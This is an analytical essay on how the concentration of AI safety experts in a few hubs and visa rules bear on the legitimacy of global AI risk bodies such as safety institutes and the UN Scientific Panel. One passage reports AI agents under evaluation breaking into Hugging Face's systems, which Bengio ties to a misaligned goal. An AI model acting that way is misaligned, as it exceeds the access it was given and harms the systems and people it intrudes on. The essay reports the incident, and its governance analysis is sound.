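# Geographic concentration of AI safety expertise and the legitimacy of global AI risk governance

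## What makes global AI risk institutions legitimate

Governments that want to manage the risks of advanced artificial intelligence rely on a fairly small number of people who know how to test it. Many of these people work in a few hubs, such as London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where AI safety organisations, funders and jobs are concentrated. The institutions they staff and advise publish findings meant for the whole world. Whether governments and publics elsewhere have good reason to accept those findings is a question of legitimacy, political theorists' term for an institution's right to the authority it claims.

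Suppose Britain's AI Security Institute tests a model before its release and reports finding no serious danger. Ghana's health ministry wants to use the model in rural clinics. Its officials have not seen the unreleased version, the test questions or the scoring rules, and they could not afford to repeat the work. They can rely on the British finding or decide on some other basis.

In September 2026 Britain itself came close to the Ghanaian position. The American developer Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the British institute, a first according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Later that month, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test further models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The institute had no legal remedy because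 it cannot compel anyone to share a model and depends on the developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

Two kinds of power matter for legitimacy. Design authority is the power to decide what an evaluation tests and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority is control of the computers, data, money and model access that an evaluation needs. The British institute has plenty of design authority, but companies decide how much access it gets to their unreleased models. A foreign government may also wonder whose interests a national institute serves. In February 2026, the American standards agency NIST wrote that its testing centre would continue to advocate internationally for "U.S. interests" as well as for high standards of measurement (NIST, 2026). Those aims may never conflict, but a ministry in Accra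 cannot easily check whether they do.

### The institutions

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain founded its institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. It describes itself as the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Some institutes, including the British and American ones, have since dropped "safety" from their names.

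The International Network links the institutes of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It dates from November 2024. A year later the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Its members test models together, and in 2026 they completed their first shared guidance for outside evaluators, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Kenya is the one clear member from the Global South, the usual label for low- and middle-income countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. (Sources differ on whether China and Singapore count.)

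The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of research on what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm. The citation for the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), includes more than ninety names and has a document number from the British science ministry.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) is the newest of these bodies. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, and its 40 experts first met in March 2026. They elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the panel assesses the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI and does not set rules.

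These bodies mostly issue findings rather than orders, although the EU's AI Office also has regulatory powers. Their authority therefore comes largely from other people relying on those findings.

### What "safety" covers

AI safety means research and policy meant to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Some definitions cover every harm, from a biased loan decision to a war. Others cover only catastrophes, such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, from July 2026, shows how broad the subject can be, with seven domains that include the economy, the environment, human rights, culture and child safety.

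A definition of AI safety can also restrict which kinds of work count. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a May 2026 meeting with participants from 13 countries, covers only technical research, mainly on general-purpose systems, so it excludes policy research and self-driving cars. A lawyer in Nairobi who studies how lending software wrongly rejects applicants works on AI safety in the broad sense but would not count under the Singapore definition. A headcount or map of AI safety researchers therefore means little unless readers know which definition it uses.

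Alignment, a narrower term, means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend or value. The term does not specify which people. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, without a threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. It treats the boundary as shifting with the tools and permissions a model has.

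Capability risk comes from what a model can do, such as deceiving people or helping someone build a weapon. Deployment risk comes from how and where people use a system, and includes wrongly excluding people from credit and giving bad answers in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training and testing AI models. In the Ghanaian case, the British institute's clean result might be correct about weapons but give the ministry no information about medical advice in Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana.

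The two kinds of risk overlap. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio attributes the incident to a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. A test of the model alone could miss the last factor because it concerns the model's setting.

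### The right to authority, and the belief in it

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy, so people who argue about whether an institution is legitimate may be arguing about different things. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, whatever anyone thinks. It has sociological, or perceived, legitimacy if people widely believe it has that right. Opinion surveys measure only perceived legitimacy, so they could show wide trust in a panel controlled by an AI company and little trust in a scrupulous panel that is unknown or disliked.

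Buchanan and Keohane had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules and penalize those who break them. Most AI institutions do neither, so the theory has to be extended slightly to cover them. It can be applied here through the idea of a content-independent reason, which is a reason to follow a rule that does not depend on first judging that particular rule to be good. Club members have such a reason if they agreed to the club's rules when they joined. The Ghanaian ministry is looking for a similar reason to rely on the finding. Because it cannot check the finding itself, its only basis for relying on it is who produced it and how.

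Perceived legitimacy matters because these institutions work only when others accept them. Buchanan and Keohane see coordination as the main value of global institutions. States may agree that an institution is needed but prefer different designs, since each design suits some interests and moral outlooks better than others. A shared standard of legitimacy lets them support the same institution without agreeing on what perfect justice would require.

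Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent of states is not enough to make a global institution legitimate, because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. They give more weight to the consent of democracies, which they treat as a presumptive requirement, but a weak democracy that would suffer badly by staying out of an institution hardly joins freely. Democracies also tend to be rich and to answer to their own voters, so an institution accountable only to them may neglect the world's poorest people. That objection applies with some force to the International Network, whose members are nearly all wealthy. At the other extreme, requiring full global democracy would make every existing institution illegitimate, because no global public exists that could exercise it.

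Their own proposal is less demanding than democracy or justice. A legitimate institution must not persist in violating basic human rights, must bring benefits that the feasible alternatives would not, and must act in line with the procedures and goals it professes. They add that outsiders must be able to challenge the institution and press it to revise its aims. These criteria don't require every country to hold an equal number of seats. An AI panel made up of Californians could meet them, provided that people in Lagos or Jakarta could contest its work and get an answer. But geography could still matter indirectly, if distance from the hubs leaves critics without the information or standing to challenge the panel.

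### Participation, procedure and results

Political scientists often sort the sources of legitimacy with terms that Fritz Scharpf applied to the European Union in 1999. Input legitimacy comes from the participation of the people affected, or their representatives, and output legitimacy comes from policies that solve the problem. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, describes both and adds throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the processes between input and output, inside what she calls the "black box" of the political system. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness.

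In the Ghanaian case, input legitimacy depends on whether anyone from Ghana, or from a country like it, helped decide which dangers to test for. Throughput depends on whether the institute published its methods, disclosed its dealings with the developer and answered to someone for its mistakes. Output depends on whether the models it passed were harmless in the clinics. These categories overlap somewhat. Schmidt concedes that a civil society group can count under input when it makes demands and under throughput when it helps draft the decision.

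Scharpf thought the EU had to rely on output legitimacy, because Europeans lacked the common identity that meaningful input requires. The world as a whole shares even less of an identity. Applied to AI, his reasoning favours letting a small group of competent experts govern and judging them by how well they prevent disasters, because there is no world electorate to consult.

The most important result of AI risk governance is the absence of a catastrophe. Ten years without one might mean that the evaluators did their work well, that the danger was never great, or that everyone was lucky. Schmidt and Wood consider procedure especially important where citizens are far from the decision and results stay unclear in the short term, and AI evaluation meets both conditions. Scholars often assume that good results can offset weak participation, or the reverse. Schmidt and Wood argue that good procedure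 cannot offset poor results or weak participation, although bad procedure can discredit both results and participation. Thorough documentation of an institute's methods therefore does not make up for a failure to consult people abroad.

### Whether governments use the advice

Since AI panels and institutes mostly give advice, a theory of when people act on scientific advice is as relevant as a theory of rule. The best-known one comes from research on sustainable development. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues argued that scientific information is more likely to influence action when it is salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. They gave the full definitions in a working paper, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*:

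- **Salience** is relevance to the choices a user faces. A farmer needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall.
- **Credibility** is scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. Users who cannot judge these for themselves go by proxies, such as who took part or which organisation has been right before.
- **Legitimacy** is the fairness of the process as the user sees it, including whether it took account of the user's values, concerns and circumstances.

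Legitimacy in this sense is narrower than in Buchanan and Keohane, covering only how users perceive the process. Salience, credibility and legitimacy all depend on who is judging, so one government can accept a document that another rejects. *From regional climate models to usable information* argues that information is usable when it is sufficiently salient, credible and legitimate, and that a surplus of one quality does not make up for a shortage of another.

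A hypothetical panel of twelve scientists, all from the Bay Area and London, assesses whether a new model is safe for public services. They test it for risks involving weapons, hacking and deception, and publish their methods. Two rival laboratories reproduce the results. An official in Washington finds the work credible and relevant, and considers the process, which included several of her former colleagues, fair. An official in Nigeria's health ministry also finds the work credible, but he needed to know whether the model gives safe advice on malaria in Hausa. The tests didn't cover this, and nobody consulted him. To him, the panel's work is credible but neither salient nor legitimate.

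If the same twelve scientists added a good test of medical advice in Hausa, their work would become salient to the Nigerian official, but it would still lack legitimacy for him because he had no part in deciding what mattered or what error rate to tolerate. If governments then nominated half of the panel, he might regard the process as fair, but the official in Washington might begin to suspect that diplomats had picked the scientists.

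Cash and colleagues describe such tensions, in which doing better on one test means doing worse on another. But they also found that bringing in more users can improve the science by adding local knowledge. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a similar tension for the UN Scientific Panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argues that too much government involvement damages scientific credibility, while complete isolation from governments makes the findings irrelevant to them. Before the panel existed, the Oxford white paper *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a design intended to achieve credibility, political legitimacy and policy impact together.

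The three tests are based on case studies of water management, crop research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries. Cash and colleagues also cite an early dispute in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, in which participants from developing countries objected to the shortage of scientists and perspectives from their countries. This dispute is the closest parallel to the one over AI. None of the cases involves a technology that a handful of companies own and can withhold from the assessors, so the framework offers little guidance on infrastructure authority.

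### Three views and where they part

Some argue that the few experts and countries able to test frontier models should lead, because the gravest risks are technical, urgent and much the same everywhere. Others would keep the existing institutions and give many more countries a real part in running them. A third group holds that those institutions based their idea of safety on the concerns of rich countries, and that the rest of the world should redefine it and build its own institutions.

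Part of this disagreement is about values. Buchanan and Keohane observe that calling an institution legitimate but flawed commits the critic to reforming it, whereas calling it illegitimate permits rejecting it, and those who would widen the present bodies differ from those who would build new ones on roughly that point. But much of the disagreement is about facts:

- Does the place where researchers live change which AI risks get attention and money, or would people anywhere arrive at similar priorities?
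- Do alignment methods from a few countries work for other languages, and whose values do they reflect?
- Can safety research take root outside the hubs, away from the main funders, employers and developers?
- Do countries that join international tests of AI models gain any design authority, or do they mostly run tests that others wrote?
- Do governments and publics trust a broader panel more, and does the breadth cost it speed or rigour?

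## Where AI safety researchers work and how visa rules affect it

The United States produces about a fifth of the world's AI safety research, based on tens of thousands of academic articles. San Francisco and London have more than two-thirds of the jobs, based on about a hundred vacancies on a specialist job board. Both figures can be true because publications and vacancies measure different things.

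### The broad count

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, counts English-language AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024. It credits an article to a country if at least one author works for an organisation there. The United States has 21% of the articles, China 12%, Germany 5%, and Britain and India 4% each. Among highly cited articles, the American share rises to 30% and the Chinese share to 16%, while India's falls to 2%.

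ETO defines AI safety very broadly. It trained a machine-learning model to pick out articles on anything commonly linked to AI safety or security, and it warns that the model makes mistakes. Its count leaves out work published only in Chinese, so China's true share is probably higher. By this count, Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has published the most articles, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, both in Beijing. Neither Pittsburgh nor Beijing usually appears on lists of AI safety hubs.

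An earlier post, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, gives the United States a much larger lead for 2018 to 2023, with 30% of all articles and 44% of the most cited. The American share is nearly a third lower in the newer count, but this cannot be a real one-year decline. The earlier post counts about 45,000 articles, so roughly 13,500 had American authors. The newer count has only 11,829, when it should have more, because it drops 2018, when the field was small, and adds 2024, when it was much larger. ETO must have changed its method, perhaps the model that selects articles or the way it matches authors to countries, but it does not explain the difference. Comparisons therefore make sense only within one series.

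Population changes the ranking more than citations do. The table divides the newer ETO counts by rounded population figures for 2024.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Population (millions) | Articles per million people | Highly cited articles per million people | Growth, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 340 | 35 | 4.8 | 66% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 69 | 36 | 4.5 | 119% |
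| China | 6,772 | 1,410 | 4.8 | 0.65 | 365% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,450 | 1.6 | 0.07 | 1,481% |

Britain and the United States have about the same number of articles per person. China has about a seventh of that number, and India less than a twentieth. Singapore is too small to make ETO's top ten for total articles, but it has 165 highly cited articles for about six million people, more than five times the American rate.

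India's growth rate looks so high mainly because the country started with so few articles. If output grew steadily in both countries, ETO's totals imply that India went from about 65 articles a year to about 1,000, and the United States from about 1,500 to about 2,500, so annual output rose by roughly 1,000 articles in each. The American lead in articles per person shrank from about a hundredfold to about tenfold.

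The newer Indian work has also had less influence so far. About 4% of India's articles count as highly cited, compared with 14% of America's. The earlier post's definition of "highly cited" compares each article only with others from the same year. If the newer series uses the same definition, how recent the Indian articles are explains little of the gap. But citations partly reflect who knows whom, so they are an imperfect guide to quality.

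All these figures classify researchers by their employer's country rather than their nationality. A Nigerian who takes a job in Berkeley adds to the American total, so an American share of 21% could include many people from other countries.

### The narrow field

Organisations that work mainly on AI safety, often with a focus on catastrophic risks, have about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff worldwide, up from about 400 in 2022, according to a list compiled in September 2025. About 600 do technical research and about 500 work on policy, governance or advocacy.

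The list does not sort organisations by country. Its largest employer is Britain's AI Security Institute, with 75 people. Chinese organisations account for about 45 positions, or 4% of the total. No organisation on the list appears to have its headquarters in Africa, India or Latin America.

The list is rough. Its compiler used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, guessed staff numbers from their websites, and entered one organisation twice with different figures. More importantly, it misses most people who work on safety in ordinary university departments or under another label, such as "responsible AI". A careful search of Chinese institutes would add names. The 4% therefore reflects membership of a particular professional community as much as who does the work.

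The essay *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* places most of the field's talent in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington, with honourable mentions for Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge. This is an insider's impression, not a count, but the one available tally of vacancies fits it. Of 112 AI safety and policy roles on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, 61 were in San Francisco, 16 were in London, and the other 35 were elsewhere or remote. The tally is undated and probably a few years old, so it is weak evidence about hiring today.

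Conference papers show more clearly how the field is changing. The three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and the middle of 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts, using a fairly narrow definition that excludes most work on fairness and ethics. AI safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

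A further search checked the safety papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, led the most papers (48), followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal (46), and Google DeepMind (42). The method favoured Mila over the companies. When papers with any co-author from an organisation are counted, Google DeepMind comes first with 107, ahead of OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. Montreal's position is odd because *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* names it among cities with plenty of technical talent but no hub, meaning a shared office for the AI safety community. Evidently, a city can produce a lot of research without such an office.

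Funding is more concentrated than authorship. Authors thanked the American foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, in 120 papers. They thanked the next most common charitable funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in ten.

Dedicated organisations account for a shrinking share of AI safety research. In 2026, 150 of 954 safety papers, about 16%, had a link to any organisation or funder in the search, compared with roughly a third for all earlier years together. The search could miss links, so 16% is a minimum, but most of the recent growth seems to have come from people outside the established community. The data does not record their countries, so they may work in cities such as Beijing and Bengaluru, or at the same universities as existing groups, such as Stanford and Berkeley.

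Panels and institutes that recruit experts through the hubs' own networks will mostly find people who live in the hubs. Searching recent conference papers instead would give them a much larger pool, though nobody yet knows how much more international that pool is.

### From fellowship to job

Someone from outside the hubs who wants to join the narrow field of AI safety usually has to cross several borders, and can be refused at each one. The rules differ greatly by citizenship, so two computer science graduates with equal records, one from Nigeria and one from India, can face different requirements.

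Both apply for a fellowship, a common way into the field. The listing *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* describes twelve weeks of mentored research, mostly in Berkeley, and offers London as a fallback for people who cannot get an American visa. (The listing carries a notice that AI generated its text, so MATS's own terms may differ in detail.)

The United States fully or partly bars nationals of 39 countries, and the ban was still in force on 1 September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*. The full ban covers 19 countries, including Iran, Sudan and Burma. For countries under the partial ban, the government has suspended visitor, student and exchange visas, according to Columbia University's *Presidential Proclamation Expands List of Countries Subject to Travel Bans*. People generally use these visas for conferences, degrees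 and short research stays. The University at Buffalo's list of countries under the partial ban includes Nigeria, Senegal, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe. India, China, Kenya and Ghana are under neither ban.

The ban is based on citizenship rather than residence, so it applies to a Nigerian who has lived in London for ten years, unless she also holds a passport from a country that is not on the list. Students get no general exemption. Higher Ed Dive reports that President Trump justified the restrictions on Nigeria partly by claiming that more than one in ten Nigerians on student and exchange visas overstay.

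Courts have removed some related restrictions but not the ban itself. In June 2026, a judge ruled against policies aimed at immigrants from the same 39 countries (The National, *US judge rejects Trump policies aimed at immigrants from 39 countries*, 2026). In August, another ruling ended a freeze on immigrant visas (those that allow permanent settlement) for nationals of 75 countries.

Britain has its own visa system, so London is an option only for people Britain admits. Suppose Britain admits the Nigerian graduate, and both graduates finish the programme and have a paper accepted at a conference in the United States. The Indian graduate can apply for a visitor visa to attend, but the Nigerian graduate cannot enter on one while the ban lasts.

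Researchers from most African countries need a Schengen visa, which covers short visits to most of the EU, to attend a conference in continental Europe. Africans paid about €60 million in 2024 for Schengen applications that were refused, up from nearly €54 million in 2023, according to an analysis by the LAGO Collective, a British research group, reported by TimesLIVE. The standard fee rose from €80 to €90 during 2024, which suggests roughly 700,000 refusals. That total includes tourists and people visiting relatives as well as researchers, and it excludes applications to Britain.

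The individual cases in the same report come from climate and health conferences, but an AI researcher would face the same process. A Sudanese climate activist spent nearly two months and hundreds of dollars on a visa application to attend UN talks in Bonn, where she was due to lead meetings. Officials refused it in less than 48 hours because they doubted that she would go home. Joseph Robert Linda, a Ugandan health advocate, raised about $4,000 to attend an AIDS conference in Munich. He learned that his visa had been refused three or four days before the conference began, too late to appeal, and took part online. The conference's organiser has moved the event between cities since 2023, after visa problems kept many delegates away from its meeting in Canada.

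Sanctions can have a similar effect to visa rules, even when no one has to cross a border. Fortune (2026) reports that NeurIPS restricted submissions on legal advice that accepting some research could violate American sanctions, then lifted the restrictions after Chinese organisations called for a boycott. NeurIPS blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers. The restrictions were brief, but Chinese researchers had reason to notice that a leading international conference is subject to American law.

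### Work visas and re-entry

Many foreign professionals in the United States hold an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled work that an employer must request. The partial travel ban does not suspend H-1Bs, so in principle the Nigerian could take a job in San Francisco even though she could not attend a workshop there.

The cost of sponsoring an H-1B worker has been uncertain since September 2025, when a presidential proclamation attached a $100,000 payment to many new petitions (*Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, Federal Register, 2025). A federal judge in Massachusetts has since voided the fee in a case brought by 20 states (*Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, CBS News, 2026), and a federal judge in California threw out the policies behind it (*Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*, Law360). In July 2026, an appeals court declined to suspend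 the Massachusetts ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026).

Envoy Global's *Understanding the $100,000 H-1B Fee* reports that by November 2026 the US government was not collecting the fee, but its appeal was still pending and it had extended the underlying entry restriction to 21 September 2027. Employers making offers today cannot be sure that the fee will stay blocked.

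The fee mainly affected people hired from abroad, because a foreign student already in the United States could switch to an H-1B without incurring it. The fee therefore favoured people who had entered the country earlier in their careers, and the travel ban now closes much of that route to Nigerians.

In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed charging $103,265 for every H-1B petition that falls under the annual cap (USCIS, *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee*, 2026). Unlike the earlier fee, this one would apply to foreign graduates of American universities. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026), petitions outside the cap would be exempt, including those from universities and some non-profit research bodies. The comment period was due to end on 24 September. The same alert mentions reports of a possible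 $100,000 fee on the scheme that lets foreign students work after graduation.

Employers also have to get through a lottery because applications exceed the cap. The lottery used to be random, but a rule that took effect in February 2026 improves the odds for highly paid workers and worsens them for others, including entry-level staff (Akin Gump, *Major H-1B Visa Changes*, 2025).

Together these rules favour large companies over small safety organisations. The technical organisations on the 2025 staff list average about nine people. Without an exemption, a six-figure fee could cost a group that size as much as another researcher, but it would be a minor expense for a leading AI company. A large company can also offer a salary high enough to improve the odds in the lottery. If the rules persist, foreign researchers who reach the United States may be more likely to work for the developers whose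 models need outside scrutiny. This prediction is based on the incentives and has not yet been tested against hiring data.

Researchers who have a job in the United States can still face uncertainty, because American immigration law separates permission to stay in the country from the visa stamp needed to enter it. They can work legally for years, fly home for a family visit and then need a new stamp to return.

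Zifan Wang, a researcher at Meta, had studied and worked in the United States for about seven years and held an O-1, a visa for people with "extraordinary ability". After he visited family and friends in China, officials refused him a new visa stamp, and he moved from San Francisco to London, according to NDTV's *Unexpected And Crazy*. The Org's *Zifan Wang* lists work on AI safety at Meta and earlier posts at Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety. The account of the refusal comes from Wang's own post in early 2026, and no official reason is public. One case cannot show how often such refusals happen, but it may make other researchers reluctant to travel, including to conferences abroad.

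Small differences at each step add up. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one applicant has a 95% chance of getting through each of four steps (fellowship, conference, job and re-entry) and another has an 80% chance. If the steps are independent, the first has an 81% chance of getting through all four and the second has a 41% chance. In reality, a fellowship leads to references and papers that support a later visa application, so an early refusal probably does more harm than this calculation shows.

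### Do visa barriers cause the concentration?

Visa rules clearly affect who gets into the hubs. Critics of concentration often cite them as one of its causes, but it is much less clear whether they explain why the hubs exist.

The American visa fee and travel ban of 2025 came too late to explain how the geographic concentration of AI safety researchers began. Most organisations on the 2025 staff list predate these restrictions, some by more than a decade. Older visa rules may have played a part.

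Moves within the United States are a better test of how much visa rules matter, because Americans don't need a visa to make them. Engineers in Dallas or Denver are free to move to San Francisco, yet *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* says that such cities have plenty of technical talent and no hub. It attributes this to the difficulty of moving for people with established lives, and to a circular problem in which nobody opens an office without a local community and no community forms without an office. Employers may also gain from being near one another. These factors would concentrate the field even if nobody needed a visa.

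Visa barriers keep people out of the hubs, but this does not necessarily spread researchers more widely. If the hubs have 100 researchers and 20 in other countries want to join them, the effect depends on what those 20 do after being refused.

| What happens to the 20 | In the hubs | Elsewhere | Hubs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They get American visas and move | 120 | 0 | 100% |
| The US refuses them and they continue at home | 100 | 20 | 83% |
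| The US refuses them and they leave the field | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| The US refuses them and they move to London | 120 | 0 | 100% |

Visa refusals lower the hubs' share of the field if the 20 researchers continue their work at home, and leave it unchanged in the other cases. So in none of these cases do refusals make the field more concentrated than an open border would. They do make the hubs less diverse if the 20 stay at home or leave the field.

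The table is based on the assumption that people move permanently, but many visits are short. A fellow who spends twelve weeks in Berkeley may go home and start a research group. A lecturer in Dakar who attends a conference every year can keep up with the field without leaving Senegal for good. For these people, a visa makes it easier to work outside the hubs, and a refusal may force them to choose between emigrating and giving up the work.

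So the claim that visa barriers concentrate expertise is more plausible for short-stay visas than for work visas. By that reasoning, the partial American ban is poorly suited to spreading expertise, because it suspends the visas that let people come, learn and leave but still allows the work visas that take them away from home for years.

### The brain-drain objection

Easier work visas could make the hubs more representative but leave other countries with fewer experts. Countries that have few experts to begin with would be affected most. If a country has ten people who can evaluate an advanced model and three move to London, its government loses nearly a third of the experts it could consult. The same loss would matter much less in India, which produces perhaps 1,000 articles a year under the broad definition.

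The objection assumes that the emigrants would otherwise have done safety research at home, but many countries may have no such jobs. A graduate in Lagos who fails to get to Berkeley may end up writing banking software, which keeps a programmer in Nigeria but adds no one to safety research. Local groups' ability to provide an alternative depends mostly on funding. Emigrants also sometimes return or work with former colleagues, and the hope of going abroad can persuade more students to train. Economists have found both losses and gains from skilled migration in other professions, with small, poor countries most exposed to the losses.

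Visa refusals may not help the home country either. In both Wang's move and the MATS fallback, people go from one hub to another. If this is the usual pattern, American restrictions will strengthen London but do little for cities such as Lagos. A shift towards London would spread expertise between two governments, which has some value when one of them loses access to a model or withdraws from cooperation, but the other 190 or so would gain little.

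Diversifying the hubs' staff serves legitimacy differently from having experts in more countries. A Ghanaian evaluator at the British institute might think to test a model's medical advice in Dagbani, which would make the institute's findings more relevant to Ghana's health ministry. But she would work for the British government, under its priorities and secrecy rules, and the ministry would still lack its own expert to check or contest the findings. Easier migration helps diversify the hubs but may leave countries like Ghana with fewer experts.

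### How to separate the effects

Records from fellowship programmes would be the most direct evidence of how visa refusals affect where researchers work. A programme such as MATS could publish, by citizenship, how many people it accepted, how many failed to get an American visa, and where everyone worked two years later. If most of those refused had moved to London, refusals mainly shift people between hubs. If most had left AI safety, refusals shrink the field. Refused fellows who stayed in the field at home would support the view that refusals spread expertise, and a good number of fellows returning home after the programme would support the case for short-stay visas. The programme would have to publish the figures in broad groups, because a table with only one Sudanese fellow would identify that person.

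The old H-1B lottery offers a cleaner comparison because it selected people at random. Winners and losers in the same year should have been alike on average, so later differences in where they lived and what they worked on would reflect the visa's effect. The new system still allows this comparison among applicants at the same wage level. AI safety alone is probably too small a field to give a clear answer, with about 1,100 staff worldwide and only some of them on H-1Bs. Researchers would need to include AI scientists more generally and assume that safety specialists respond to visas in the same way.

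The travel ban allows a third test, because it was extended to Nigeria in December 2025 but not to Ghana. Researchers could follow people who took their first degrees in each country, before and after that date, and see whether they publish from home, from London or not at all. If Nigerians publish more from home relative to Ghanaians, that would suggest that open borders had been drawing researchers away. If they publish more from London, that would suggest that the ban had redirected them, and if they publish less everywhere, that the field had lost some of their work. Exchange rates, university strikes and local funding could also affect publishing differently in the two countries, so a convincing study would compare several countries on each side of the ban.

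Much of the data already exists, because conference papers list their authors' affiliations on the first page. Adding a country to each of the 2,328 safety papers would take far less work than classifying all 55,794. This would show where the unaffiliated majority of the field works, but finding out where those authors come from would require their education histories or a survey.

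## The case for a small group of experts and countries

The case for leaving AI risk mainly to a small group has four premises. Researchers learn faster when they work near one another, their funders and the laboratories whose models they study. Few countries build frontier models, so few need to agree. Small groups also decide quickly. Finally, everyone benefits from preventing a catastrophe, so an institution that prevents one can earn authority even over people who had no part in running it.

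The British government drew on parts of this case when it organised the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The premises don't depend on one another. A diplomat might believe ten countries can settle the important questions but see no reason for their experts to live in San Francisco.

### Working near the laboratories

Much of what a good evaluator knows is unpublished. Evaluators who share an office can learn from each other why a test failed last month or that a result did not hold up. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues for spreading the field out, but concedes that drawing people away from the Bay Area, London or Washington could do net harm if concentration has large benefits. The essay does not estimate the size of those benefits.

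The need for secrecy strengthens the case for a small group. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that companies cannot adequately test for some national security risks because they lack knowledge of the most extreme cyber and biological threats (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Intelligence agencies have that knowledge but lack the unreleased models. A good test needs both, and neither companies nor intelligence agencies will share their secrets with 190 governments. Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, was proud that the country's Frontier AI Taskforce had brought together leading AI researchers and the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency (*Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly*, 2023).

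The usual objection to concentrating expertise is groupthink, since people who share offices, funders and friends may also share blind spots. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* raises this worry, but observes that the British and Bay Area communities already have different priorities and do better work because they argue. A defender of concentration could conclude that two or three rival hubs are enough. That seems right for disputes the hubs already know about, but is less convincing for dangers that neither community would think to test for, such as an AI model giving bad malaria advice in Hausa.

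Being close to the laboratories does not guarantee access to their models either. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the British institute. The secrecy argument justifies having a small number of cleared testers with model access, but it does not obviously justify having the rest of the field in the same few cities, since most of those people never handle secrets.

### Why few countries might be enough

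Political scientists call cooperation among a small number of states minilateralism, a term that the political economist Miles Kahler coined in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021). The journalist Moisés Naím popularised it in 2009 in *Minilateralism*. He proposed bringing together the smallest number of countries that could have the largest impact on a problem, and called this the "magic number". For climate change he put it at about 20, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75% of greenhouse gas emissions.

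Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change*, separates three reasons why a small group might succeed where a large one fails:

- **Easier bargaining.** Negotiators have fewer interests to reconcile and fewer side deals to strike. Ten countries form 45 pairs, while the UN's 193 members form 18,528.
- **Club benefits.** Members can create something valuable, such as lower tariffs, and keep it from countries that refuse the rules.
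- **Recognition of power.** Strong states get a privileged role and accept special duties in return, which may keep them inside a wider system they would otherwise ignore.

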